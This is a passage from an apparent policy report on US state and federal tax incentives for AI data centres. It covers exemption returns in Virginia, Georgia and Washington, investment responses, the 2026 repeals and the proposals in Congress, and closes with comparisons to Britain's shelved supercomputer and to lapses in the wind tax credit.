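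Georgia's first evaluation, in 2022, borrowed Virginia's estimate of 90 percent because too few companies had used the exemption to provide data. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, replaced it with an estimate from a nationwide database of data centres. They used a fixed effects regression, which removes lasting differences between places, such as climate, to focus on the effects of changing conditions, and they adjusted for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They concluded that 70 percent of Georgia's data-centre activity would have come without the exemption.

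This is better evidence than a cost scale, but it has weaknesses. Justice and Shepherd had to estimate employment at each data centre from its floor area. States may also pass exemptions when they already expect a boom, which would make the exemptions look more effective than they are. And a regression can count the same project twice. Suppose Georgia and a neighbour each expect ten data centres, and Georgia's exemption draws three of them across the border. Georgia then has 13 and its neighbour has seven, a gap of six, although Georgia gained only three and the two states together gained none. Justice and Shepherd tried to allow for competition from neighbouring states, but this is difficult to do fully.

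### What Virginia gets back for each dollar

JLARC estimated in 2024 that Virginia gets back 48 cents in other state revenue for every dollar of tax it gives up through the exemption. The average for all the state's incentives was 41 cents, and the return on Virginia's other tax exemptions was 17 cents, according to a column in Cardinal News. The 2019 estimate for data centres was 72 cents. Part of the drop may come from better records, since companies now have to report their savings every year and the exemption has turned out to cost more than the state thought.

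The 72 cents assumes that the exemption caused 90 percent of the activity. If it caused all of it, the return would be 80 cents, and other shares reduce the return in proportion:

return per dollar forgone = 80 cents × counterfactual share

With Georgia's 30 percent share, Virginia would get back 24 cents. If the 48-cent figure is also based on a 90 percent share, it would fall to 16 cents.

On this way of counting, the exemption costs Virginia money even if every data centre came because of it. But the method treats all the forgone tax as a loss, and a state loses no tax by exempting a data centre that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The real cost is the tax it could have collected from those that would have stayed. For each dollar forgone, that gives:

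gain from keeping the exemption = (share × R) − (1 − share)

where R is the other revenue that all the exempt data centres bring in per dollar forgone. R is 80 cents on the 2019 figures and about 53 cents on the 2024 ones, if those also assume 90 percent.

| Share of activity due to the exemption | Return as the state counts it, 2019 figures | Return as the state counts it, 2024 figures | Gain or loss from keeping the exemption, 2024 figures |
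|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72¢ | 48¢ | +38¢ |
| 65% | 52¢ | 35¢ | about 0 |
| 30% | 24¢ | 16¢ | −54¢ |
| 10% | 8¢ | 5¢ | −85¢ |

The exemption therefore benefits Virginia only if it accounts for more than about 65 percent of the activity. The calculation assumes that companies that stay after a repeal would buy as much equipment as before. It also leaves out local taxes. Data centres provide 31 percent of Loudoun County's tax revenue, so the county could lose heavily from a repeal that helps the state.

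The result is clearer in Georgia, where Justice and Shepherd estimate that the state gave up $474 million in 2025 and recovered $42 million through activity that the exemption caused, for a reported loss of $433 million. If 70 percent of the activity would have stayed and paid the tax, repeal would have brought in $332 million and cost the state the $42 million, leaving it about $290 million better off. That is still a large sum, but a third less than the reported loss.

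### Washington with and without an exemption

Washington State's history is unusually informative because the state has twice switched from taxing data centres to exempting them. In December 2007 the attorney general confirmed that data centres could not use a tax break meant for manufacturers. Yahoo and Microsoft then stopped building there, according to *Data Center Equipment* (2017) by Washington's JLARC, the state's legislative auditors. In 2009 Microsoft said it was moving the servers for Azure, its cloud service, out of the state because of local tax laws. Lawmakers had hesitated until then, according to ProPublica, which investigated the tax break with The Seattle Times. They passed an exemption for rural data centres the next year.

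Washington's sales tax exemption covered only data centres that began construction in certain periods, with a nine-month gap in 2011 and 2012. During the gap, several companies built or expanded in Oregon, which has no sales tax. Williams and Kilani found that the industry's revenue in Washington also dipped when no exemption was available, though the recession contributed to the fall in 2009.

They also compared two data centre markets in the state. Quincy, a farming town with cheap hydropower and a sales tax exemption, was growing by roughly 10 percent a year, while Seattle, which had no exemption, was growing by about 3 percent. Quincy's power saved a five-megawatt data centre about $4 million a year compared with California. A centre that size held about $80 million of servers, so a 10 percent sales tax would have added $8 million every two or three years. The tax could therefore have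 cancelled most of the savings from cheap power, which makes it plausible that companies cared about the exemption.

Williams and Kilani concluded that the sales tax was discouraging data centre construction in Seattle. Washington tested this in 2022 by extending the exemption to data centres in and around the city. Companies saved about $42 million over the next four years, but they used the exemption only to refurbish existing sites, not to build new ones. JLARC's *2026 tax preference review* (2026), also from Washington's auditors, recommends letting it expire. Seattle's land and power were probably too expensive for the exemption to make up the difference.

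Taxes seem to have moved projects when a company had a similar site in the next state, but to have done little for places with other disadvantages. This fits the Washington State Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup* (2025), which lists tax incentives as a siting factor alongside energy, permits, ownership costs and speed. Nothing in Washington's history suggests that Microsoft or Yahoo ended up with fewer servers in total. Microsoft moved its servers, and the companies that avoided Washington in 2011 built in Oregon instead.

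### Why state estimates don't add up to a national one

Suppose five states each have 20 data centres, and each would lose six of them if it alone repealed its tax exemption, a counterfactual share of 30 percent. Together, the five exemptions are responsible for fewer than 30 of the 100 data centres, because a company that leaves one state usually moves to another that has an exemption. If all five states repealed together, moving would no longer avoid the tax, and firms would cancel only the projects that were not worth building anywhere once they had to pay it.

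The state shares at least set an upper limit on the national loss. A data centre that would stay and pay the tax while neighbouring states offered an exemption would surely stay if they offered none, so the loss across the five states could be anywhere from zero to 30 data centres. Virginia's 90 percent is too high to be a very useful limit. Georgia's 30 percent would be more useful if it held elsewhere, but to estimate where in the range the national loss would fall, we would still need to know how firms' total investment responds when equipment becomes more expensive everywhere.

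### How investment responds to faster deductions

The best evidence comes from federal depreciation rules, because a company can't avoid them by moving to another state. In *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017), Eric Zwick and James Mahon studied the tax records of more than 120,000 firms during two periods when Congress allowed faster deductions. The change was worth most to industries that buy long-lived equipment, which would otherwise have waited many years for their deductions, and little to industries whose equipment wears out quickly. Zwick and Mahon compared investment growth in the two groups to get the estimates mentioned earlier, 10 percent for 2001 to 2004 and 17 percent for 2008 to 2010. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as large ones, and firms responded mainly when the deductions saved them cash immediately.

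In *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy*, Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues (2024) did a similar study of the 2017 tax law, comparing firms whose taxes it cut by different amounts. Firms with an average tax cut raised their US investment by about 20 percent relative to firms with no change. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimated that the law would increase the stock of US corporate capital by about 7 percent in the long run. The law both introduced full expensing and cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, so these figures overstate the effect of expensing alone.

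These studies allow a rough estimate of how AI firms would respond if support ended nationwide. At a 21 percent tax rate, a dollar of servers costs a profitable company 79 cents after tax with full expensing and about 82 cents under the ordinary five-year schedule, so losing full expensing would raise the cost by 3.3 percent. If every state charged the average sales tax, the cost would rise by 7.52 percent. The table first applies the Congressional Budget Office estimate from the previous section, that investment falls by 0.7 percent when equipment costs 1 percent more. It then applies a response two to three times as strong, as Zwick and Mahon found.

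| Support that ends nationwide | Rise in the cost of servers | Fall in purchases, budget office estimate | Fall in purchases, stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expensing | 3.3% | 2% | 5–7% |
| All state sales tax exemptions | 7.5% | 5% | 11–16% |
| Both | 11.1% | 8% | 16–23% |

The table exaggerates the second change, because some data centres already pay sales tax. Even so, most of the estimates are well below Georgia's 30 percent and small compared with the growth in AI spending. At the past two years' growth rate, a 23 percent cut would return spending by the four largest builders to its level about six months earlier.

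### Do these estimates apply to AI firms?

Zwick and Mahon's results probably overstate how strongly hyperscalers would react, because hyperscalers are far larger than most of the large firms in that sample. But most hyperscalers now spend more than their operations bring in. If that makes them behave like the cash-short firms in the study, losing an immediate deduction could affect them more than its lasting value suggests.

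A bigger problem is that the study compares firms with one another. If faster deductions lead one firm to order more machines, a manufacturer can usually supply them. But if every AI firm wants more chips and the factories are already full, the firms can only bid up the price. Austan Goolsbee's *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1998) found that a 10 percent investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, with the largest increase for goods with long order backlogs. On that evidence, ending a tax break during a chip shortage would lower the price Nvidia can charge, so the number of chips sold would fall by less than the table implies.

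A shortage of electricity can have the same effect. According to a forecast in JLARC's 2024 report, Virginia's power demand would double within ten years if nothing held data centres back. Building enough power plants and lines to meet even half of the unconstrained demand would be difficult. Suppose 100 developers each want to build a data centre, but the grid can connect only 50. If repeal drives 30 developers away, the remaining 70 can still fill all 50 places. In a survey, 30 percent of developers could truthfully say that the exemption decided their plans, yet repeal would not reduce construction. Construction would fall only if more than half of the developers left.

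This argument weakens as shortages ease. Chip makers are adding factories, and developers can put generators on site. The queue for grid connections may also be shorter than it looks, since the Washington State Department of Revenue workgroup pointed out that utilities have to sort real requests from speculative ones. If demand for AI fell, chips and power would no longer limit construction, and losing a tax break could then reduce it by as much as the table implies, or more. Repeal would therefore reduce construction least during a boom.

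### Would repeal send data centres abroad?

States compete with one another for data centres, but Congress has to consider competition from other countries. Defenders of the federal tax breaks warn that repeal would send data centres abroad. Some AI work could move, because a model in training doesn't need to be close to its users and a company can train it wherever power is cheap.

Full expensing looks too small to drive such a move, though. Williams and Kilani's figures imply about $16 million of servers per megawatt. Losing expensing would cost 2.6 percent of that, or about $416,000, which is about $83,000 a year over five years. The difference in power costs between Washington and California was about $800,000 a year for the same megawatt. AI servers cost more than the servers of 2018, but even at three times the price, the loss would be about $250,000 a year. A company that accepts the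 larger difference in power costs within the United States is unlikely to leave the country over expensing alone.

State sales taxes could matter more. Most rich countries refund value-added tax to businesses that buy equipment, so a company can often install servers there without paying any lasting tax on the purchase. If every US state taxed servers, companies would pay about 7.5 percent more for them in the United States. That might push some projects abroad if a foreign site was already almost as good. But foreign sites have drawbacks too, including US export controls on advanced chips and customers who want their data kept at home.

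The research on the 2017 law gives another reason to doubt the warning. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that when US multinationals invested more abroad, they also tended to invest more at home, because the two kinds of investment supported each other. A tax change that reduced US investment would therefore not necessarily increase it elsewhere. This may be less true of AI chips while they are scarce, since someone in another country will probably buy a chip that nobody installs in Texas. The industry would then have moved, but its total computing power would be much the same. That would be a serious loss for a government that wants AI infrastructure at home, but it would not force AI firms to cut back sharply.

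### Evidence that could settle the question

The Cardinal News columnist Dwayne Yancey argues that the only way to know whether Virginia's exemption is a giveaway is to end it and see whether data centres leave. That would answer the question for Virginia. To answer it for the industry, researchers would also have to find out where the data centres went:

| What the exemption did | Purchases in the state that repeals | Purchases in other states | Companies' total purchases |
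|---|---|---|---|
| Gave firms a windfall | No change | No change | No change |
| Decided only where they built | Fall | Rise by about as much | No change |
| Decided whether they built | Fall | Little or no rise | Fall |

Washington state is now running something close to this test. It has taxed replacement servers since July 1, 2026, but new data centres can still get an exemption (E&E News, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition predicted that the change would reduce employment and tax revenue (GeekWire, 2026). If he is right, companies will replace servers more slowly in Washington than in Oregon, which has no sales tax. The pace will be similar in both states if companies would have replaced their servers without the old exemption.

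Server purchases in the first few months could be misleading, because companies had a reason to buy replacements before July and would have bought fewer afterwards even if the tax had no lasting effect. Data from 2027 and 2028 will be more useful. Researchers should also look at small operators separately, since steady purchases by a hyperscaler could hide a sharp fall among firms that rely on loans.

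The most useful data would be each company's yearly server purchases by state and a list of cancelled projects with any replacements elsewhere. Governments collect only some of this and publish less. Virginia now requires companies to report their spending and tax savings every year. Washington's law bars its tax department from releasing the information it uses to decide who qualifies, and ProPublica found that the department refused a state senator's request for job numbers at individual sites. Even full disclosure by one state would not show whether a project that left had been cancelled or moved. Several states would have to share their records, or the companies would have to publish their purchases by state.

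## How quickly can governments withdraw support?

A government can stop granting new tax breaks overnight, and several US states did so in 2026. Taking a tax break away from a data centre that already has one is harder because of contracts, possible lawsuits and worries about a state's reputation. A firm can still change its plans if it can't get support for its next project, but it can't take back its investment in a finished data centre that loses support.

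| How support ends | What firms lose | Case | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled expiry | New claims after a date fixed in advance | The US chip credit, for factories not begun by the end of 2026 | More than four years |
| Pause on applications | New approvals, for the time being | Ohio's sales tax exemption, May 2026 | None |
| Repeal with grandfathering | New approvals, for good | New Jersey's data-centre tax credit, August 2026 | About two months after the first vote |
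| Repeal that also ends existing benefits | Future savings at sites already running | Washington State's exemption for replacement servers, July 2026 | Three months |
| Cancelled spending | Money promised but not yet paid | Britain's Edinburgh supercomputer, August 2024 | None |

The length of notice doesn't reliably predict how much harm a withdrawal causes. Ohio gave no notice, but companies that already had agreements kept them. Washington gave three months' notice, but it ended a benefit that some companies had probably counted on when they built their facilities.

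### Why so many states changed course in 2026

Uncapped sales tax exemptions became far more expensive as companies bought more servers. Virginia's cost $673.5 million in 2022 and $1.94 billion in 2025. In Texas, the yearly cost stayed between $5 million and $30 million from 2014 to 2022, passed $150 million in 2023, and will reach at least $1.3 billion this year, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (2026).

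State forecasters have underestimated the cost of these tax breaks even over short periods. In 2024 Ohio projected, based on earlier years, that its tax break would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion (CBS News, *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*). Texas's projection for 2028–29 is $3.3 billion, already far above the original $14.6 million. The state's chief revenue estimator, Brad Reynolds, expects the next projection to be "significantly higher" because Texas has since approved many more data centres (KERA News, *Texas lawmakers question billions in tax breaks for data centers*, 2026).

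Voters also objected to data centres, which many connect with their electricity bills. Residential prices have risen more than 10 percent since 2024, according to figures in Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). By mid-November, voters had backed limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided this year.

In some states the same legislators changed their minds. New Jersey's Senate approved the state's tax credit unanimously in 2024 and voted 35 to 4 this summer to cancel what remained of it. Virginia's Senate voted 36 to 4 in 2023 to let the largest investors keep their tax exemption on purchases for up to 15 years longer. Political support lasted about three years, far less than the 15 a company might have planned for. Senator Richard Stuart now wants to repeal the exemption and calls his 2023 vote "probably the worst vote I ever made"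 in SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers*.

Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills to cut back data-centre tax breaks in 2026, but only eight states passed one, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Ian Boccaccio, the tax consultant quoted earlier, told the Wall Street Journal in September that the opposition was "a passing fad" that would be over in two years. The November results make it less likely that the opposition will fade so soon, though a slump in construction might ease the dispute by reducing the cost of the exemptions and the demand for power.

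### States that stopped making new deals

Ohio's legislature voted in 2025 to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change. Republican leaders planned to override the veto in March 2026. The Senate president, Rob McColley, argued that data centres no longer needed the exemption, partly because Ohio had recently let them generate their own power (WVXU, *Ohio GOP leaders plan override of DeWine's veto*, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta signed a letter asking the House speaker to keep the exemption. They warned that abruptly cutting off new agreements could "significantly impair the ability to finance, construct and secure tenants" for data centres (WVXU, *Big tech, unions ask Ohio leader to leave data center tax break*, 2026).

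In May DeWine himself ordered a surprise pause on new applications while a legislative committee studied the industry. A Columbus union leader told reporters he worried that developers still finalising plans or permits might reconsider.

The pause hardly affects some of the companies that signed the letter. Amazon, Meta and Google hold contracts that exempt any data centre they build in Ohio from the tax until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively, according to documents described in WVXU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). The contracts cover sites the companies haven't chosen yet. The pause therefore affects mainly firms without an agreement, which are probably smaller or newer to the state and more dependent on loans. Any that compete with Amazon for customers now have to pay a tax that Amazon doesn't.

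Ohio's legislators have not agreed on what should follow the pause. A wider data-centre bill stalled in June after House members objected to extending the sales tax exemption. Another bill, which would bar new exemptions from October 2027, had its first Senate hearing in late November. The Columbus Focal's *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026) considers it unlikely to pass with only weeks left in the session.

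In February, Illinois's governor announced a two-year suspension of the state's sales tax exemption. The governor of Massachusetts also paused a data-centre programme, and Oregon paused its subsidies while officials study them. Governors can act faster than legislatures, but a new governor can reverse a pause just as quickly. A developer deciding whether to borrow for an Illinois site has to guess what will happen after the two years.

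New Jersey's repeal is permanent, but News From The States reported that it would not affect the one project that had already won support. The state had set aside $500 million in tax credits for AI data centres and promised half of it to CoreWeave, a cloud company. The Assembly voted 74 to 4 on June 30 to eliminate the uncommitted $250 million (Seewald, *Legislature votes to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits*, 2026), and the Senate followed two days later. Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the bill on August 27 (*Sherrill’s weak data center reporting is barely better than Murphy’s subsidy*, 2026), and it took effect immediately.

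CoreWeave's award is worth $50 million a year for five years towards a $1.8 billion data centre in Kenilworth, according to SJ Climate News. That is about 14 percent of the project's cost, far above the 3 to 7 percent that the four largest builders get on average. CoreWeave has borrowed heavily against its chips, so cancelling the award could have left a funding gap that was hard to fill. The state can still reduce or revoke the credits if CoreWeave fails to create the 143 promised jobs or keep them there for ten years.

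Maine went furthest in 2026, and is the only state to have repealed all its tax breaks for data centres.

### Washington ended benefits that companies already had

Washington's tax on replacement servers comes from a law that Governor Bob Ferguson signed around the start of April. It took effect on July 1 and covers data centres in rural counties and around Seattle. Rural data centres that had qualified by refurbishing an old site lost their exemption on the same day. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* (2026) gives July 2038 as an expiry date for exemption certificates, so some companies may have expected another 12 years. Bloomberg Tax's *Washington DOR Modifies Sales and Use Tax Exemption for Rural Data Centers* (2026) reported that the revenue department published its notice explaining the change only about four weeks before it took effect.

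A company that replaces its servers every five years buys three sets in 15 years, two of which are replacements. The law therefore removes about two-thirds of the exemption's value over that period, but still exempts the first purchase, which is the one states compete for.

This comes close to an abrupt reversal, though a small one. Ferguson's office expects the change to raise $60 million a year, less than a three-thousandth of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Ferguson now also wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centres, which would raise a little more than $25 million a year, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* (Robinson, 2026). The legislature would have to approve that change.

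### Virginia added a tax instead

Virginia came close to a much larger withdrawal. Its sales and use tax exemption runs until 2035 for most data centres, 2040 for a company that invests $35 billion and creates 1,000 jobs, and 2050 for one that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500. The Senate's budget would have ended it on January 1, 2027, about ten months after DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026) described the plan to clients. The House wanted to keep the exemption but require data centres to meet environmental conditions, including removing most on-site fossil-fuel generators by July 2027. The Data Center Coalition said that many existing sites could not meet these conditions, so the House plan might have ended the benefit for some companies too.

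It is unclear whether Virginia can legally break its agreements. Stuart said that the agreements acknowledge that the legislature can change state policy, and that one legislature can't bind the next. But Virginia's JLARC warned in 2024 that denying Amazon its extension could lead to legal challenges, because Amazon had negotiated its deal with the state assuming it would receive the extension.

Virginia's two legislative chambers reached a deal in June, after missing their budget deadline. They kept the exemption and taxed data centres' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and would owe about $9.6 million. The state must refund operators any revenue from the tax above $600 million a year, so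 the tax recovers at most about a third of what the exemption costs.

A state can collect a new tax from every data centre immediately, including those with exemption agreements, without breaking any promise. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that even operators that generate their own power have to report that power and pay the tax. The industry criticised Virginia's new tax, which should raise $1.2 billion, but it had offered the state $1.1 billion over two years. The offer is some evidence that operators preferred a moderate, predictable tax to the risk of losing the exemption.

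Virginia's data center tax exemption could still end early. A joint legislative subcommittee has to recommend ways to raise money from the industry by December 15, 2026. Its chair, Luke Torian, has opposed ending the exemption early. Its vice-chair, Louise Lucas, said at the first meeting that she did not intend to back down (WTVR, *Virginia lawmakers begin data center tax exemption review*).

New findings from JLARC have strengthened Lucas's case. The auditors now assume that the exemption causes only about half of the activity at Virginia's data centres, instead of 90 percent or more, and put the state's return at 22 cents per dollar, according to Heckt's *JLARC: Data center tax break accounts for 60% of Virginia's incentive spending*. Under the earlier formula, these figures imply that keeping the exemption costs the state about 28 cents per dollar of tax waived, before counting local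 taxes.

### The two Texas bills

Texas legislators filed at least five bills on November 9 to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The bills would all end it for new centres but differ on the 138 that Texas has already certified. HB 167, by Representative Trey Martinez Fischer, would let existing certificates run to the end of their terms. SB 293, by Senator Joan Huffman, would end them on the day the law takes effect, according to her announcement in FOX 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation*.

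The table applies the two bills to a data centre that has a 15-year certificate and bought $1 billion of servers just before repeal. It assumes prices stay the same.

| | HB 167 | SB 293, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Applications still pending | Denied | Denied |
| Existing certificates | Continue until they expire | End at once |
| Tax on replacements, every five years | $0 | $125 million |
| Tax on replacements, every three years | $0 | $250 million |

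A company whose first servers arrived after repeal would owe another $62.5 million under SB 293. Texas certified 59 of the 138 data centres in the first seven months of 2026, and many of those are probably still under construction. Their owners would have the least time to adjust, and those who had borrowed close to their lenders' limits would have the most trouble paying.

SB 293 would break with Texas's usual practice. The state has historically treated such incentives as commitments, according to Mondaq's *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (2026), but at a July hearing senators discussed whether to keep honouring them. Twenty-three of the 31 senators had signed Huffman's bill by the end of its first day. The bill must also pass the House, which the other party will control from January, so legislators may bargain over how to treat existing certificates.

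HB 167 would take effect on September 1, 2027, or immediately if two-thirds of each chamber voted for it. A company that started planning when legislators filed the bill would have had about ten months at most, which is enough time to bring forward an order for servers but not to build a large data centre.

Texas has already used a faster way to hold up projects. In August the governor ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the main state grid and paused approvals until the audit was finished. In September he also told the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. Neither step needed a vote, and a developer can't make up for a missing grid connection by paying more tax, as it could for a lost tax break.

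### Proposals in Congress

Senators have put forward at least four plans that would reduce support for data centres. They would affect companies at different times:

| Plan | Main change | When a company would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Warner (Democrat) | Ends full expensing for AI data centres | When it next buys equipment |
| Wyden (Democrat) | Ends several tax breaks and taxes data-centre revenue | When it next invests, and every year it earns revenue |
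| Moreno (Republican) | Taxes state and local incentives at 100 percent | When it benefits from an incentive |
| Hawley (Republican) | Ends Opportunity Zone benefits for data centres | When it raises money from investors |

Mark Warner's bill would apply to a data centre that uses at least 20 percent of its capacity for AI, unless the building had a high environmental rating. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, mostly by making companies pay sooner. Companies would pay about $32 billion more through 2033 and about $2 billion less over the following three years. The government would collect about $26 billion of the total in the first four years. The total could range from $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion, depending largely on how many data centres met the 20 percent threshold and how many earned the environmental rating.

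The $6.9 billion that companies would pay in 2027 is less than 1 percent of the $1 trillion that Moody's expects six large builders to spend that year. That would be a small shock for the industry as a whole, but it would come when most of those builders are already spending more than they earn.

Ron Wyden's plan could cost companies more. Besides ending full expensing and taxing revenue, his draft would deny data centres Opportunity Zone benefits, the research credit and the tax advantages of privately held property trusts. Wyden's staff suggested a low single-digit rate for the revenue tax in August. A tax on revenue can take a large share of profit:

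share of profit taken = tax rate ÷ profit margin

At 4 percent, the tax would take a tenth of the profit of a company that keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. A company that keeps 10 cents would lose 40 percent of its profit, and one that keeps 2 cents would owe twice its profit. The tax would hurt young cloud companies with thin margins much more than hyperscalers, unless they could pass it on to customers. Senator Ruben Gallego has suggested a rate of 10 percent, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). That rate would take all the profit of a company with a 10 percent margin.

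In a white paper, Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee proposed some protection for older investments. A data centre would pay 20 percent less tax if 20 percent of its assets, by original cost, dated from before 2024. The largest operators would not get the discount, and small local operators would be exempt unless they sold to a hyperscaler. The staff chose the cut-off because the current boom began around the end of 2023, so the discount would do little for a company that had bought nearly all its servers since then. Their plan to end full expensing is gentler because it would apply only to new data centres.

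Bernie Moreno's bill would offset support that states have promised not to withdraw. Ohio can't easily cancel its contracts with Amazon, Meta and Google, but a federal tax equal to the value of their exemptions would cancel the benefit. The money would go to the US Treasury, not to Ohio, the state Moreno represents. States would also have little reason to offer new incentives if Washington taxed away their full value. Josh Hawley's bill is the narrowest of the four and would mainly affect developers who raise money from investors with capital gains.

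### What could pass in 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee. They will probably have 55 or 56 seats in the Senate, so they will need four or five Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. Akin expects the parties to agree most easily on removing existing tax breaks, since both Hawley and Wyden want to exclude data centres from Opportunity Zones. A new tax on revenue looks harder to pass.

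Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass any of the plans separately but could attach one to a larger bill. Congress has to renew highway funding, which is more than $100 billion short, and it has to raise the federal debt limit in the second half of 2027. Warner's bill would cover less than a third of the highway gap, so it could only be part of a package. President Trump, who has urged voters to welcome data centres, would have to sign the final bill unless Congress could override his veto.

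Companies will therefore probably have months of warning before any federal change. They can use that time to borrow less or bring some orders forward, but they can't protect the servers they will need in 2029 from the change.

### Britain's cancelled supercomputer

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced less than a year before. The largest was an £800 million exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. An exascale machine can do a billion billion calculations a second, and this one was expected to be 50 times faster than any in the country. The other £500 million would have funded supercomputers for AI research.

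The government said its predecessor had made billions of pounds of unfunded commitments, which the Conservatives dispute. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. John Womersley, an adviser to the university, told Times Higher Education that people in Edinburgh had known that the project "wasn't nailed down" but had expected it to go ahead.

In June 2025, ten months after cancelling a supercomputer at Edinburgh, the government promised up to £750 million for a very similar one. It also said it would expand a national network of AI supercomputers at least twentyfold by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge*. The new funding nearly matched the original amount, but researchers were probably delayed by more than ten months, because the government had not yet given firm details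 of the new machine's capacity when it announced the funding.

The £800 million the government withdrew was small beside American tax breaks, but the project depended on it completely. The university couldn't replace the money and had to stop, whereas a hyperscaler that loses an exemption of about 6 percent can pay the tax and carry on. The government didn't need to pass a new law or wait for a contract to expire.

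Womersley also warned against putting too much money into the very largest machines, saying that ten times as many research problems need one a tenth as powerful. Several smaller machines would also be safer in a budget crisis, because a government could cancel some and leave researchers with the rest.

### Contracts, phase-outs and caps

A contract gives a company the strongest protection against sudden withdrawal, but the government then carries the risk that costs will grow. Under Ohio's contracts, the state's costs depend for about 30 years on how much Amazon, Meta and Google decide to spend. The state's development director has suggested renegotiating, though she expects the companies to decide based on their own business interests. State representative Tristan Rader hopes that the threat of new taxes will get them to negotiate.

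Contracts also protect large companies better than small ones, because a state is more willing to negotiate a special deal with a company that promises to invest $35 billion. But even a large company's contract may not prevent a dispute. Amazon bought more than 800 acres in King George County, Virginia, for $169 million and reached an agreement with the county. A new majority took over the county board in January 2024 and voted to rescind the agreement and renegotiate it. Amazon sued the county in 2025 over its right to build there.

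Companies can also reduce the damage through their contracts. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) advises those in Virginia to revisit the timing of their purchases, their agreements with tenants and the prices in their contracts if the exemption is narrowed or repealed. A clause that passes a new tax on to the tenant can move the cost from a developer with little cash to a hyperscaler with a lot.

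A phase-out gives every company time to adjust, including those without contracts. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers a year in a state with a 6.25 percent sales tax. If the exemption ends at once, the company owes $62.5 million in the first year and every year after. If the state phases the tax in over five years, the company owes $12.5 million in the first year, $25 million in the second, and the full $62.5 million only in the fifth. Over those five years, the state collects $125 million less than if it had ended the exemption at once.

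The phase-out also weakens the incentive to rush. Bringing $1 billion of orders forward saves a company $62.5 million if it beats an overnight repeal, but $12.5 million if it moves them up by a year during the phase-out. Fewer companies would overbuy in one year and leave suppliers short of orders in the next.

Grandfathering is usually simpler than a phase-out, but it can leave a state paying for a long time. Under HB 167, certified data centres in Texas could keep buying untaxed servers in any quantity for up to 20 years. Texas could limit the cost by honouring existing certificates only up to the investment each company originally promised, or only for one more round of replacements. Alabama did something similar this year when it tightened the time limits on its tax breaks.

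A cap works best if a government sets it at the start. New Jersey could end its programme calmly partly because it had fixed the total at $500 million and knew how much it had promised. New York considered capping the subsidy for each project. But a cap can cause sudden losses if the state pays claims in the order they arrive. With $3 billion of claims and a $1 billion limit, the state would pay the first $1 billion in full and reject the rest. If it instead paid the same share of every claim, a company expecting $60 million would get $20 million, which would be easier to borrow against than an uncertain chance of the full amount.

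If Texas had capped its exemption at $100 million a year in 2013, companies would have reached the limit by 2023, before most of the current boom. They would then have planned their AI data centres expecting to pay most of the tax, and legislators would now have much less to repeal.

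## How sharply would firms cut back after lost support or a price shock?

Wind and solar developers cut back sharply when governments withdrew support. US wind installations fell by 92 percent in 2013, and Spain's solar installations fell by at least 97 percent in 2009. AI firms would probably cut back much less after losing a tax break, because nearly all their revenue comes from customers. The energy cases still show how deadlines distort construction and how retroactive cuts frighten lenders.

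### US wind power and its expiring tax credit

The federal production tax credit pays a wind farm's owner for each kilowatt-hour the farm generates in its first ten years. In 2014 it paid 2.3 cents. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012), Congress let the credit expire three times between 1999 and 2004 and restored it retroactively each time. It lapsed again briefly at the start of 2013. The table gives rounded industry counts for the first three lapses and figures from Evwind's *U.S. Wind Energy Construction Booms After 92 Percent Drop in 2013* for the fourth.

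| Years | Installed before the lapse | Installed after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2000 | about 660 MW | about 70 MW | about 90% |
| 2001 to 2002 | about 1,700 MW | about 400 MW | about 75% |
| 2003 to 2004 | about 1,700 MW | about 400 MW | about 75% |
| 2012 to 2013 | 13,131 MW | 1,084 MW | 92% |

These falls look worse than they were because developers had rushed to finish projects before each deadline. In 2012, they expected to complete about half of the year's capacity in November and December. Compared with the roughly 6,800 megawatts installed in 2011, developers installed about 6,300 megawatts more in 2012 and about 5,700 less in 2013. The 2012 increase was larger than the 2013 shortfall, so the rush could account for the whole drop.

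Congress restored the credit within days, so 2013 shows only the effect of a short interruption, not whether wind developers could do without the credit. Even so, developers needed much of the year to restart, and according to RMI, an energy research group, they installed no large turbines in the second quarter.

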